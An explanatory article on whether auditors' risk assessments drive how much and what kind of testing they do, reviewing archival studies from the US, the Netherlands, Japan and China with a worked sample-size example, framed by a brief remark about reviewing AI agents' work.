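# The weak link between auditors' risk assessments and how much they test, and what it suggests for review of AI agents' work

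## The audit risk model and what a risk-adjusted test plan looks like

A financial audit is an independent check on a company's published accounts. Auditors cannot examine every transaction, so professional standards require them to test more, or test better, where they judge an error to be more likely. Studies comparing risk ratings with test plans in real audit files since 1989 have mostly found that the plans follow assessed risk loosely and change little from year to year, although some found a clearer response. People who review the work of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as writing software largely on their own) are also advised to look hardest where the risk is greatest, which raises the question of whether their checks follow the risks they identify.

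### What an audit file contains

An audit team keeps its records in a file of working papers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires the papers to cover the planning, tests, evidence and conclusions in enough detail for an experienced outsider to follow. The papers include the audit program, the written list of tests that the team plans to carry out on an account or on the whole engagement. Auditors who are new to a client also read the previous year's papers to help plan the current year's work, so they usually have a finished program to copy. Researchers call an audit program sticky when it stays largely the same from year to year, whatever happens to assessed risk. Research that uses these files is called archival, as distinct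 from experiments with invented cases.

Auditors test particular claims about an account, called assertions because management makes them, openly or by implication, whenever it publishes financial statements. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* has five classes of assertions, and two matter most here. Existence is the claim that an asset existed at the balance-sheet date, and valuation is the claim that the financial statements record it at an appropriate amount.

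Accounts receivable, the money customers owe the company, shows the difference, and most of the file studies cover this account. A company may record a sale to a customer who never ordered anything, so the debt does not exist. It may also record a real sale to a customer who is about to go bankrupt, and that debt exists but is worth less than the books show.

Auditors usually test receivables with customer confirmations. The auditor writes directly to a selection of customers, asks whether they agree with the balance in the client's books, and receives the replies directly, which leaves the client little chance to alter them. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* includes existence among its examples of assertions for which a confirmation can supply good evidence. Valuation is not among those examples; a customer can agree that it owes $10,000 and still be unable to pay. If customers do not reply, the auditor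 turns to substitutes such as later cash receipts or shipping documents. Confirmations and these substitutes are substantive tests, meaning tests of the recorded amounts themselves. A test of controls checks the client's own safeguards, for example whether a manager approved each payment.

### From assessed risk to detection risk

The audit risk model connects the auditor's judgment about the client to a decision about testing. Audit risk (AR), for a single account, is the chance that the account contains a material error which nobody catches. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. Three things have to go wrong, and the PCAOB's *AS 1101* has a definition for each:

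- Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that the account contains a material error before anyone considers the client's own controls.
- Control risk (CR) is the chance that those controls fail to prevent or catch the error.
- Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss an error that is there.

The model multiplies them:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Multiplication is appropriate because each term takes the previous one as given. Control risk concerns errors that would otherwise occur, and detection risk concerns errors that have already slipped past the controls. The auditor cannot change the first two terms, which would be what they are even if nobody audited the company. The auditor therefore chooses an acceptable audit risk, assesses inherent and control risk, and solves for the remaining term:

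DR = AR / (IR × CR)

The riskier the client, the less detection risk the auditor can accept, and the stronger the tests have to be. This was already the American rule when researchers did the early studies of audit files. It was in the PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, a standard that the profession's own institute wrote in the 1980s and the PCAOB replaced in 2010.

An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, gives a slightly longer version. It splits detection risk into AP, the risk that analytical procedures (comparisons of figures with expected values) and other substantive tests miss the error, and TD, the risk that a detailed test of individual items also misses it. With audit risk at 5%, inherent risk at its maximum, control risk at 50% and AP at 30%, the auditor can accept a TD of 33%. If the auditor relies only on the detailed test, AP is 100%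 and TD equals detection risk.

The PCAOB offers the longer version of the model as an aid to thinking and cautions that it does not include every factor. Many auditors rate risk as low, medium or high instead of using percentages, and some researchers doubt that the model describes how auditors plan at all. It is still a useful yardstick because it shows whether testing should increase or decrease as assessed risk changes and, with a few assumptions, roughly by how much.

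### What a plan can change

Suppose the acceptable detection risk falls. The auditor can respond through the nature, extent, timing or staffing of the work.

Nature means which tests the auditor performs. *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing* (Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen, 2008) explains that a letter a bank sends straight to the auditor is stronger evidence than a bank statement that has passed through the client's hands, and that both are stronger than a reconciliation the client prepared. Extent means how much testing the auditor does, for example how many invoices or customers. Timing means when the auditor does the testing. An auditor who tests receivables in October has to consider what happens between then and the year end in December. This concern grows with the length of the gap, so higher risk is a reason to move the work towards the year end. Staffing means who does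 the work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the skill of the people with significant responsibilities and the amount of supervision they receive should match the assessed risk.

The PCAOB expressly allows auditors to reach the same assurance through different mixes of the nature, extent and timing of their tests. But a larger sample does not make up for a test that is unsuited to the risk. For example, sending 200 confirmations instead of 20 will not tell the auditor any more about whether customers can pay.

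This freedom makes auditors' responses to risk hard for researchers to measure. If a team responds to higher risk by sending a more experienced auditor or moving a test from October to January, a count of sample items won't show the change. According to Blay and colleagues, a 1999 literature review by Bedard, Mock and Wright found that most studies examined the nature and extent of testing, and very few examined its timing.

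### A worked example

Take two accounts of $1 million each and a target audit risk of 5% for both. The figures are invented.

Account A has many difficult items and poor controls. The auditor sets inherent risk at 1.0 and control risk at 0.8, which puts the chance that the account contains a material error at 80%. To keep audit risk at 5%, detection risk has to be 0.05 / 0.8, or 6.25%, so the tests can miss no more than one such error in sixteen.

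Account B is routine, with an inherent risk of 0.4 and a control risk of 0.5, so the chance of a material error is 20%. Detection risk can be as high as 0.05 / 0.2, or 25%, which means the tests may miss one error in four.

To turn these percentages into sample sizes, the auditor needs a tolerable error, the largest error that the account could contain without causing concern. Let it be 5% of the balance, or $50,000. Suppose also that the auditor expects to find no errors, that larger items have a proportionally larger chance of selection, and that a faulty item is wrong by its full amount. If 5% of the balance is wrong, each selection then has a 95% chance of landing on something correct. The chance that *n* selections all look clean is 0.95 to the power *n*, or roughly e^(−0.05n). Setting this equal to detection risk and solving gives:

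n = −ln(DR) / 0.05

Rounded up, the sample size is 56 items for account A and 28 for account B. The approximation also agrees with an illustration in the sampling standard, although that illustration concerns a test of controls. The PCAOB considers that finding no deviations in 60 items can give acceptable comfort that the true deviation rate is no higher than 5%, and the approximation gives −ln(0.05) / 0.05 = 59.9.

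The risk-adjusted plan thus uses 84 items. Suppose now that the team practises uniform checking, i.e. gives both accounts about the same scrutiny regardless of their risk. It can do so with the same total effort, with more or with less:

| Plan | Items on A | Items on B | Audit risk, A | Audit risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted | 56 | 28 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Even split of the same effort | 42 | 42 | 9.8% | 2.4% |
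| Uniformly heavy | 56 | 56 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Uniformly light | 28 | 28 | 19.7% | 4.9% |

With an even split, audit risk on account A is almost twice the target, while account B gets more assurance than the target requires. Uniformly heavy checking meets the target on both accounts but takes 112 items, a third more than necessary. Uniformly light checking takes less work but leaves account A with an audit risk of nearly one in five.

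The even split would also miss more material errors overall, about 12 across a hundred such pairs of accounts, compared with about 10 for the risk-adjusted plan (a quarter more before rounding). No division of the 84 items does better than 56 and 28. The size of the gap depends heavily on how far apart the risks are. If one account were only twice as risky as the other, an even split would miss about 6% more errors than the best split, which hardly seems worth much planning. If it were twenty-five times as risky, an even split would miss 2.6 times as many.

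Because of the logarithm, each halving of the client's risk takes about 14 items off the sample, whatever the starting point. With inherent risk at its maximum, lowering control risk from 100% to 50% cuts the sample from 60 items to 47, or by roughly a fifth. So even a team that followed the model exactly would change its sample sizes by a smaller percentage than its risk assessments.

The calculation also assumes that an auditor who looks at a faulty document will recognise the fault. Auditors sometimes miss faults, and the PCAOB treats this risk separately, as nonsampling risk. A tired junior who checks 56 invoices may provide less assurance than the formula implies.

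### Differences between clients and changes over time

The research addresses two questions, which need different data. The first, about level, is whether riskier clients get stronger tests than safer ones. The second, about change, is whether the tests at a given client get stronger or weaker as its risk rises or falls.

A researcher can answer the question about level by comparing one audit file from each of many clients. Blay and colleagues did this with 78 audits from 1996 to 1999, each for a different client and all from one office of a Big 4 firm (one of the four largest accounting firms). This design cannot show what happened at a client when its risk changed. That requires files from the same client for at least two years.

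Comparing companies and comparing years can give completely different answers about whether auditors respond to risk. Suppose accounts A and B belong to two different companies, and neither company's risk changes for five years. The auditors test 56 items at the first and 28 at the second every year. Comparing the companies would show a full response to risk, while comparing the years would show none, even though the auditors did what the model implies. An unchanged test plan is a failure only if the risk has changed, so a researcher who reports that test plans barely change from year to year also has to show that risk changed over the same period.

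Keeping last year's sample size is mainly a danger when risk is rising. If the controls over account B collapse and control risk goes from 0.5 to 1.0, the sample should grow from 28 items to 42. A team that still tests 28 runs an audit risk of about 10%, twice its target. If the controls over account A improve and control risk drops from 0.8 to 0.4, 42 items are enough, and a team that still tests 56 wastes some effort but stays within its target.

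Some of the flatness in real files may also be legitimate. Under the older American standard, an auditor who thought it too laborious to assess inherent risk was to set it at the maximum and plan accordingly. An auditor could do the same with control risk where evaluating the controls would be inefficient. A firm that did this everywhere would test its safe accounts as heavily as its risky ones, and the standard allowed it. The PCAOB also sets a minimum, requiring some substantive testing of every significant account however good the controls are. For receivables, it currently requires auditors to send confirmations or obtain equivalent evidence directly from an outside source, with an exception where experience suggests that this is not feasible. The rule in force from 1992 to 2010 left more to judgment. According to the PCAOB's archive, auditors were to use their risk assessment in deciding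 whether to confirm receivables at all.

The way risk is measured adds further uncertainty. The firm that Blay and colleagues studied rated risk as low, medium or high, and a client's risk can rise a good deal without leaving the middle category. The rating is also the auditor's own opinion, so if a team fails to notice that a client has become riskier, neither its rating nor its tests will change, and the file will look consistent. Tests can also change for reasons unrelated to risk, because the PCAOB wants auditors to vary part of their work from year to year so that clients cannot predict it.

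## Studies of American audit files, 1989 to 1999

Experiments had already suggested that auditors respond to risk before researchers began to compare risk ratings with test plans in real files. *Auditor Evidential Planning Judgments* (Wright and Mock, 1988) describes two such experiments from 1981. Mock and Turner gave auditors a realistic case and asked them to choose sample sizes for four tests of the client's revenue. The auditors planned larger samples when the client's controls got worse, although the original planned sample size markedly influenced their answers. Joyce and Biddle also found that auditors substantially increased their samples when controls got worse, but were reluctant to reduce their samples when controls improved.

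Real audits differ from these cases in ways that could weaken the response. The team has last year's program in front of it and limited hours, and it may have to justify any change to that program to a manager.

### Plans that changed little

Bedard (1989), in *An Archival Study of Audit Program Planning*, asked auditors which tests they had changed since the previous audit and why. Most tests had stayed the same. According to the literature review in Luo (2011), *Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?*, auditors who had made changes most often cited the quality of the client's internal controls or favourable past results. For example, a team would cut a test because controls had improved or earlier testing had found no errors. Inherent risk had no significant association with the changes.

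A clean result is a reasonable ground for testing less, but its value as evidence depends on how much the team tested. In the worked example, the team tested 28 items from account B. If 5% of the balance had been wrong, the team would have had about a one in four chance of finding nothing. Halving the sample to 14 items would raise that chance to about one in two. A team that keeps cutting its sample after each clean year will find fewer and fewer errors, regardless of the state of the client's books.

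Mock and Wright (1993) compared auditors' ratings of engagement-wide and account-specific risks with their test plans over two years. As Luo reports, they found no significant association between the level of risk and the nature of the tests. The extent of testing did vary with certain risk factors, especially the number of errors in earlier years. Under the audit risk model, the test plan should depend mainly on inherent and control risk, but the ratings of these risks had no strong connection with it. When a client's risk changed between the two years, its test plan did not change accordingly.

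Past errors mattered in both studies, while inherent risk mattered little, possibly because a past error is a fact recorded in last year's file, with an amount and an explanation. A reviewer may well ask what the team has done about it. An inherent risk rating is a judgment about what might go wrong, and a change in it does not point to any particular test.

The result on changes is harder to interpret because the ratings may have changed very little. Fukukawa, Mock and Wright (2006), in *Audit Programs and Audit Risk*, found risk ratings quite stable from one year to the next, which they described as consistent with earlier research. Only clients whose risk changed provide evidence of whether auditors respond to change, and a two-year comparison may include few of them.

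DiPietro, Mock and Wright (1994), in *An Investigation of Adaptability in Evidential Planning*, found that tests varied by industry but did not follow risk closely. A firm with a standard program for each industry would produce this pattern, because its auditors would test a retailer and a manufacturer differently even if they had not assessed the risk of either.

### Seventy-four manufacturing clients

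Mock and Wright (1999), in *Are audit program plans risk-adjusted?*, revisited the question with a wider set of risks and several improvements in method. They randomly selected 74 manufacturing clients, 42 in general and 32 in high-technology manufacturing, and gathered risk ratings and test plans for accounts receivable from the working papers. Because every client was a manufacturer, differences between broad industries could not be mistaken for a response to risk.

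Fukukawa and colleagues later used virtually all of these risk factors in a study in Japan. Their list includes the client's profitability, the turnover of its managers, the attitude of its accounting staff, changes in its information system, and the number of unusual transactions in receivables. Mock and Wright measured the nature of testing by the number of tests, and its extent by the share of the engagement's planned hours assigned to receivables.

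A few of these risks were statistically associated with the test plans, both in their levels and in their changes. Mock and Wright give the examples of management aggressiveness, meaning how far the client's managers lean towards bold rather than conservative accounting, and the inherent risk of an existence error. It makes sense that the second would matter for receivables, because auditors can readily respond to it with customer confirmations.

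The programs again changed little over time, and auditors did many of the same tests across a broad range of engagements. Mock and Wright concluded that the response to risk was limited but larger than in earlier research. The details, with those for 1999 also drawing on Luo, show that the two studies disagree about which part of the plan responded:

| Part of the plan | Mock and Wright (1993) | Mock and Wright (1999) |
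|---|---|---|
| Nature of tests | No significant association with the level of risk | Some association with changes in risk, including changes in ratings for single assertions |
| Extent of tests | Association with the level of some risks, especially past errors | No significant association with risk ratings; extent followed the previous year's extent |
| Changes from year to year | Plans did not respond to changes in risk | Programs changed little, with some response to a few risks |

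In the 1993 study, riskier clients got more testing but not different tests. In the 1999 study, the choice of tests responded somewhat to risk, but the amount of testing followed the previous year's amount. Both studies found a weak overall link, but they differ on whether auditors respond to risk by changing the amount of testing or the kind of tests. Neither finding on that point is a firm basis for conclusions by itself.

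The small size of the 1999 sample is one reason for caution. With 74 clients, a risk factor that accounts for 5% of the variation in test plans has only about an even chance of reaching the usual level of statistical significance, so the study could easily miss a modest but real response. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a researcher who tests twenty risk factors unrelated to a plan should expect one of them to appear significant by luck. The association with existence risk is easier to believe than most because there is an obvious reason for it.

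Researchers usually measure the overall strength of such a link with adjusted R², the share of variation in one measure that a statistical model explains, corrected for the number of variables. Fukukawa and colleagues report values mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 for their own models of test plans, and consider these comparable to the results of earlier, mainly American, research. If so, the risk ratings and other client characteristics in the earlier models typically left at least 70% of the variation in plans unexplained.

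Part of the unexplained variation comes from differences between auditors, so that figure does not mean that they ignored risk in 70% of their decisions. In a 1988 experiment, Wright and Mock gave 21 experienced auditors from three large firms the same invented client, an appliance manufacturer with strong controls. The auditors had to divide 150 hours among three kinds of work on the inventory: analytical review, physical observation and detailed tests. They largely agreed on what makes evidence good, ranking its quality first, its amount second and its cost a distant third. But they disagreed about which kind of work best met these criteria, and they divided the hours differently.

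If 21 auditors plan one client's audit differently, then the plans for 74 clients with different auditors will also differ for reasons unrelated to risk. This variation weakens the measured association between risk and testing, even if every auditor would test more at a riskier client. Comparing two years of the same engagement avoids most of the problem, provided that the same people plan both audits. The weak response to changes in risk is therefore better evidence of how auditors respond to risk than the weak association across clients, as long as the ratings actually changed.

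### Ratings that hardly vary

Faulty ratings could also explain a weak link between ratings and tests. Waller (1993) examined this possibility with files from KPMG Peat Marwick, one of the largest accounting firms. The firm required its auditors to rate inherent and control risk for each assertion of each significant account. Waller had about 5,000 of these ratings from 215 audits, covering trade receivables, inventory and trade payables. He also knew, for each assertion, whether the auditors had found an error larger than the tolerable amount.

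Requiring auditors to rate each assertion separately is useful only if the risks differ between assertions and auditors notice. The risks did differ, since the rate of detected errors varied significantly between assertions within each account. But auditors typically gave every assertion in an account the same rating. They also usually set control risk at its maximum, probably to save the effort of evaluating the controls.

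Ratings like these cannot guide an audit plan, as the worked example shows. The true control risk was 0.8 for account A and 0.5 for account B, and the risk-adjusted samples were 56 and 28 items. If the team sets control risk at 1.0 for both, the formula gives 60 items for A and 42 for B. Both accounts get more testing than they need, but A gets less than one and a half times as many items as B instead of twice as many. If the team also rates inherent risk at 0.7 for both, halfway between the true values of 1.0 and 0.4, the formula gives 53 items for each account. The team can therefore follow the audit risk model exactly and still test both accounts equally.

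The same thing happens within a single account. If existence and valuation are both rated "medium", the auditor can't use the ratings to choose between confirming balances with customers and reviewing which customers can pay. The auditor has to choose on some other basis, and the most readily available one is last year's audit program.

Flat ratings also make the response harder to detect. If half the clients in a sample have high control risk and half have low, a researcher can compare two groups of equal size. If nine clients in ten have the maximum rating, the comparison depends on the remaining tenth, and the researcher needs almost three times as many files to estimate the difference with the same precision. Waller found no significant association between inherent and control risk ratings, but control risk was so often at the maximum that an association would have been hard to detect.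 Mock and Wright reported in the same year that control risk had no strong connection with test plans. If their files resembled Waller's, a shortage of variation may have been part of the reason.

In Waller's data, auditors found more errors in assertions with higher inherent risk ratings, but the association across all assertions was weak. It was considerably stronger for the most important assertion in each account. Waller interprets this to mean that auditors think carefully about that one assertion and fill in the others mechanically.

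Luo reports that Waller found no significant association between control risk and the rate of errors. Luo also cites work from 1985 and 1987 in which auditors' detailed assessments of controls had no association with the errors in receivables, inventory and payables. Some more specific features of a client, including its liquidity and profitability, were associated with those errors.

These findings weaken the case for treating every departure from the ratings as a failure. If a rating is a weak indicator of where the errors are, it is a poor guide to testing, and an auditor may do no worse by giving more weight to past errors or the client's finances. But for an account's most important assertion, the auditors' ratings were informative, so a testing plan that ignores them leaves out useful evidence about where the errors are.

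Detected errors are an imperfect standard, however, because auditors find more errors where they look harder. Waller adjusted for detection risk, which should reduce this problem, but nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed.

### Questionnaires, accounts and measures

The main advantage of all these studies is that they concern decisions made on real audits, where an auditor who left out a necessary test could face a failed audit. In an experiment, participants can say they would double the sample without having to find anyone to do the work.

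Audit firms keep their working papers confidential, so the researchers often did not see them. Fukukawa and colleagues, who used the same method as earlier archival studies, explain that a member of the audit firm completes a questionnaire from the papers. If the file does not contain an answer, the respondent may answer from memory. Their response rate of 82% was about twice that of the earlier studies, which suggests that fewer than half of the engagement teams in those studies returned usable answers. Teams with orderly files may have been more willing to reply, in which case the published results could overstate how much auditors responded to risk.

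The people who rated the risk usually wrote the test plan too, so they could choose ratings to fit the tests they already had in mind. A team that had decided to repeat last year's tests could repeat last year's ratings as well, and a team that wanted to cut a test had a motive to lower the rating first. Both habits would strengthen the association between ratings and plans, so it is striking that it was still so weak.

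Other features of the design probably made auditors look less responsive to risk than they were. The number of tests is a crude measure of their nature, because a team can replace a weak test with a strong one without changing the count. The share of hours can also stay the same when testing increases. If a client becomes riskier throughout and the team raises its hours on receivables from 100 to 150 and its total hours from 1,000 to 1,500, the share for receivables stays at 10%.

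Fukukawa and colleagues also changed how they measured two of the risks. The 1999 study placed the client's industry on a scale from rapid decline to rapid growth, with stability in the middle. Rapid decline and rapid growth may both mean higher risk, so if auditors test more in both cases, a straight-line analysis can show no effect. Fukukawa and colleagues also departed from the 1999 study by using the control risk rating that auditors make after testing the controls, reasoning that this rating determines the substantive tests.

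Accounts receivable is a sensible account to study because it is often large and prone to error, but auditors have limited freedom in how they test it. Wright and Mock mention that confirming receivables was one of the few procedures professional standards required in 1988, although auditors could still vary its extent and timing. Accounting firms also required procedures of their own. Mock and Wright found the same tests on many engagements in 1999. Some of that uniformity may have come from rules, and an account with fewer required tests might have shown more variety.

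The evidence also comes from a narrow part of the profession. Luo notes that earlier studies had concentrated on large accounting firms, and most of the files came from the early 1990s. Quadackers, Mock and Maijoor applied the design to eight clients of four Dutch firms in *Audit risk and audit programmes* (1996), and researchers have since repeated it with small Chinese firms and in Japan.

The largest gap in the American studies is in the timing and staffing of audit work. Fukukawa and colleagues point out that Mock and Wright provided little evidence on either. O'Keefe and colleagues (1994) counted the hours worked at each rank rather than the number of tests. They found that junior and senior staff spent more hours on clients with higher inherent risk, but managers and partners did not.

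## Repeat studies in the Netherlands, Japan and China

Auditors in other countries or at smaller firms might match their testing to risk more closely than those in the American studies. Quadackers and colleagues looked into this in a small Dutch study, using documents from the audits of eight clients and follow-up interviews. They recorded the auditors' ratings of inherent and control risk, as well as risk factors, which are specific features of a client such as the turnover of its managers or the quality of its internal audit department.

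Audit programs and risk assessments both differed substantially between the Dutch clients, but less from one year to the next. Within the assessments, the risk factors changed more over time than the inherent and control risk ratings did.

Luo lists this study among those that found static programs, but one detail suggests that programs did respond to risk. The audit program changed in only two of the eight engagements, and those were for the two clients with the most changes in risk factors. If program changes were unrelated to risk, that match would occur by chance about once in 28 times. However, eight clients are too few to settle the question, and interviewees also mentioned influences other than risk, such as a change in the audit team. A new team might both notice new risks and rewrite the program for unrelated reasons.

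### Risk ratings and test plans at 235 Japanese clients

Fukukawa, Mock and Wright had far more files for *Audit Programs and Audit Risk*, covering 235 clients. They asked a well-established Japanese firm to pick every *n*th client from a list sorted by industry and division. The data cover accounts receivable in the 2001 and 2002 audits. The average engagement had 1,022 planned hours, 125 of them for receivables. Total planned hours ranged from 32 to 8,268.

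Respondents rated most risks on a scale from 0 to 100 and ticked a box whenever an answer came directly from the working papers. They ticked it for 74% of answers on average, and for 83% to 95% of the inherent and control risk ratings. The ratings that matter most for the audit risk model therefore came mostly from documents rather than memory.

Fukukawa and colleagues had reasons to expect Japanese auditors to respond less to some risks than American auditors did. People rarely sued auditors in Japan, so an auditor had less to fear from missing an error. Many companies relied on a main bank that also had a say in running them, which made ordinary measures of financial strength less informative. Each company also had corporate auditors, whom the shareholders elected to check on management, but many observers doubted that they were effective. External auditors might therefore have reacted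 little to signs of weak governance.

The ratings varied widely between clients. The inherent risk of an existence error ranged from 0 to 90 with a standard deviation of 21 points, and control risk ranged from 0 to 100 with about the same spread. The lack of variation that Waller found in KPMG's ratings therefore cannot explain a weak link between risk and testing across these clients.

The study measured the extent of testing in five ways. For each, respondents marked a point on a scale from 0 ("less than normal scope") to 100 ("greater than normal scope"), with normal scope at 50. Two measures covered confirmations, one by number of customers and the other by amount in yen. The other three covered valuation tests (such as estimating how much the client will fail to collect), validity tests of the recorded sales, and cutoff tests, which check that the client recorded sales in the right year.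 The study measured timing as the share of receivables hours that fell around the balance-sheet date, and staffing as the share that partners and managers worked.

To measure the nature of testing, the researchers replaced the simple count of tests with a persuasiveness score. The score is a weighted sum of the extents of the tests, with a weight of three for confirmations, two for the average of valuation and validity tests, and one for cutoff tests.

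| Part of the plan | Average in 2002 | Average change from 2001, up or down | Adjusted R², levels | Adjusted R², changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmations, by customers | 53 | 2.3 | 0.147 | 0.308 |
| Confirmations, by amount | 67 | 1.5 | 0.135 | 0.236 |
| Valuation tests | 56 | 0.7 | 0.157 | 0.227 |
| Validity tests | 47 | 1.0 | 0.193 | 0.339 |
| Cutoff tests | 47 | 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.231 |
| Persuasiveness (0–600) | 329 | 7.5 | 0.177 | 0.307 |
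| Staffing | 35% | 4.5 points | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| Timing | 46% | 3.1 points | 0.128 | 0.110 |

The models explained between 12% and 19% of the variation in plans across clients. A further model, for the share of audit hours spent on receivables, explained a proportion in the same range. Fukukawa and colleagues consider this comparable to the American results, although the link had been expected to be weaker in Japan. As expected, governance had little influence on the plans. But low profitability was associated with more or stronger testing in five of the nine models.

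The client's total assets were the most frequent predictor, significant in seven of the nine models. Auditors tested smaller clients more heavily relative to normal scope. The researchers count small size as a risk, since larger companies usually have better-organised controls. But convenience could also explain the result, because a small client has fewer customers and the audit team can easily write to most of them. So even the 12% to 19% may not all be a response to risk.

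The models also included ratings of the inherent risk of existence errors, the inherent risk of valuation errors, and control risk. Only three of the 27 coefficients on these ratings (three in each of nine models) were statistically significant, and one or two would be expected to be significant by chance.

The connection between risk and testing seems to have weakened after auditors rated the risks, when they planned the audit. They evidently based the ratings themselves on what they knew about a client. Client characteristics explained 55% of the variation in ratings of the inherent risk of valuation errors, mainly through the amount of judgment that the receivables required, and between 20% and 28% of the variation in the other ratings.

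The models of plans included client characteristics alongside the ratings. If poor profits lead an auditor to raise inherent risk and then to test more, the model may attribute the extra testing to profitability and make inherent risk look irrelevant. But this overlap can't explain the models' low overall fit, which includes the contribution of both.

### Small changes and larger ones

The plans barely changed between 2001 and 2002, in line with the American studies. The five measures of extent changed by an average of 0.7 to 2.3 points out of 100. The risk ratings also barely changed. Inherent risk changed by about 0.9 points for existence and 1.0 for valuation, and control risk by 1.2. The highest and lowest values the study reports for its rating scales are all multiples of 2.5. If respondents could change their ratings only in steps of 2.5, at least six clients in ten had the same inherent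 risk ratings in both years.

Because the ratings were so stable, the unchanged plans do not show that the auditors ignored the ratings. But the stability raises doubts about the ratings themselves, because some of the underlying facts changed much more. The average change was 11 points for the client's information system, 9 for management turnover and 8 for cash flow. In the Dutch study, too, risk factors varied more over time than inherent and control risk.

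Some of these changes may have had no bearing on receivables. For example, a company can replace its finance director without affecting whether its customers' debts are real. Auditors may also have copied last year's ratings. The data collection may have made the ratings look more stable too, because respondents supplied both years together, and someone unsure about 2001 could easily have repeated their 2002 answer.

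To find out what happens when risk does change, Fukukawa and colleagues selected 145 clients whose change on at least one risk factor was in the top quarter. Among these clients, the models of changes in plans had an adjusted R² of 0.110 to 0.339 and fit all five measures of extent better than the models of levels did. When a client became less profitable, its auditors sent more confirmations and assigned more experienced staff. Changes in inherent and control risk were significant in six of 24 possible places, compared with three of 27 for levels.

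This is better evidence of a response than Mock and Wright's American studies produced. It also fits the idea that differences between auditors obscure the link across clients.

However, the result depends on a minority of engagements. Validity tests changed by an average of one point across all clients but by 40 points at one client, and a few changes that large can account for much of a model's fit. A client could also qualify for this group through a single risk factor, so overall risk may hardly have changed for some clients in it.

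For timing and staffing, the two parts of the plan that the American studies had mostly left out, the models instead fitted slightly worse for changes than for levels. The Japanese data give little support to the idea that auditors who seem unresponsive in the amount of testing may be responding to risk by changing who does the work and when.

### How far to trust the adjusted R²

The figures in the table probably overstate the explanatory power of risk. The researchers used a stepwise procedure to choose among 32 candidate variables. This procedure adds or removes one variable at a time according to its F value, which compares the improvement in fit with the remaining unexplained variation. They kept every variable with an F value of at least 1.

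That is a low threshold, since a variable unrelated to the plan will pass it by chance about one time in three. It is also the exact point above which an extra variable raises adjusted R², so the procedure keeps any variable that improves the figure the study reports. Adjusted R² corrects only for the variables in the final model, not for those the procedure tried and rejected.

Suppose all 32 variables were unrelated to the plans and to one another. By a rough calculation, about ten would still enter each model, and adjusted R² would average around 0.07 with 235 clients and around 0.11 with 145, instead of zero.

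By this standard, the models of levels contain some real signal, but less than the 12% to 19% implies. The nine models had 36 significant results, when about 14 would be expected by chance, which supports this reading. Among the models of changes, those for confirmations and validity tests are well above the chance level, the one for staffing is only a little above it, and the one for timing is right at it.

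The same calculation undermines another of the study's findings. When the researchers analysed the largest and smallest quarters of engagements separately, adjusted R² rose to between 0.264 and 0.680. They suggest that auditors may use different strategies for engagements of different sizes. But each quarter has only about 59 clients, and with 32 candidates, luck alone would produce an adjusted R² of about 0.3, so many of those models may reflect little more than chance.

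Other features of the study lower the figures. Adjusted R² measures how closely the data fit the model, and imprecise answers worsen the fit even if auditors respond strongly to risk. If risk explains 40% of the variation in testing, but only 70% of the variation in the recorded ratings and 70% of that in the recorded plans is genuine, the measured R² will be about 0.20 (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7). That is close to the best of the Japanese models of levels.

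The "normal scope" scale is a likely source of such imprecision because each respondent decides what normal means. Suppose accounts A and B from the worked example, with samples of 56 and 28 items, belong to different clients. If each partner considers the sample normal for that client, both will mark 50, and their answers will show no response to risk even though the sample sizes fully reflect it.

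Answers varied between clients, with standard deviations of 21 to 28 points, but some of this spread may come from different ideas of what is normal. Testing of normal scope should average about 50, yet the average for confirmations by amount was 67. Fukukawa and colleagues suggest that Japan's weak economy made auditors pay more attention to valuation. That could explain the above-average score for valuation tests, but not the still higher score for confirmations, because a confirmation provides little evidence of whether a customer can pay. Different ideas of normal matter less in a comparison of two years, since the same respondent will probably apply the same idea to both. This may be another reason the models of changes fitted better.

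Auditors can also replace one test with another. Say a team has 100 hours for receivables and learns that the client's controls have failed. It may move 20 hours from validity tests to confirmations, which supply stronger evidence. The team has responded to the risk, but its total hours are the same. A researcher who expects every test to increase will count the extra confirmations as a response and the reduction in validity tests as a failure to respond.

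The main Japanese analysis had this weakness because it looked only for increases. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis that allowed for reductions and found the pattern in the example. When control risk rose, auditors confirmed a larger amount of receivables and did fewer validity tests. Falling profitability also went with more confirmations and fewer validity tests. Clients with fast technological change had more of their receivables work at the year end but a smaller share of total hours.

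Fukukawa and colleagues call this clear evidence of substitution, which seems too strong for an exploratory analysis with so many combinations to search. All the measures of extent rose and fell together. Clients with more validity tests usually had more cutoff tests as well, with a correlation of 0.755. If substitution were the main way auditors respond, clients with more of one test would tend to have less of another. This suggests that substitution explains only part of the weak link, but does not rule it out, because some respondents may simply have marked high on every scale.

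The persuasiveness score does not solve the problem, because it counts confirmations as the strongest evidence whatever the risk. A team that worries customers cannot pay would be sensible to move 20 points of extent from confirmations to valuation tests, but doing so lowers its score by 40.

### Ten small Chinese firms

Luo extended the research to smaller firms outside the Big 4. Luo used personal contacts to obtain data on 104 manufacturing clients from ten firms in three Chinese provinces. The audits were for 2007, when new Chinese standards modelled closely on the international ones took effect. The median engagement took only 80 hours. The average was 28 hours at one firm and 1,352 at another.

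The firms rated each client's risk from 1 to 9. Three firms rated clients consistently higher or lower than the others, so Luo adjusted their ratings to make them comparable, then counted every client rated above 3 as higher-risk. The average rating was 4.8 in the higher-risk group and 1.3 in the lower-risk group. Only three clients were rated above 7, and partners explained that they do not accept clients they consider very risky. Luo therefore compared very low-risk clients with moderate-risk ones, so a weak response is less surprising than it would be if the higher-risk group had included clients close to fraud or bankruptcy.

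The thesis has data for only one year, so it can only compare clients with one another, though it often describes its results as responses to increases in risk. The main comparisons are below. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if risk made no difference.

| | Lower-risk clients | Higher-risk clients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total audit hours | 284 | 402 | 0.403 |
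| Total hours, large clients only | 584 | 602 | 0.935 |
| Total hours, small clients only | 70 | 73 | 0.872 |
| Seniors' share of hours | 36% | 23% | 0.0002 |
| Juniors' share of hours | 37% | 55% | 0.0002 |
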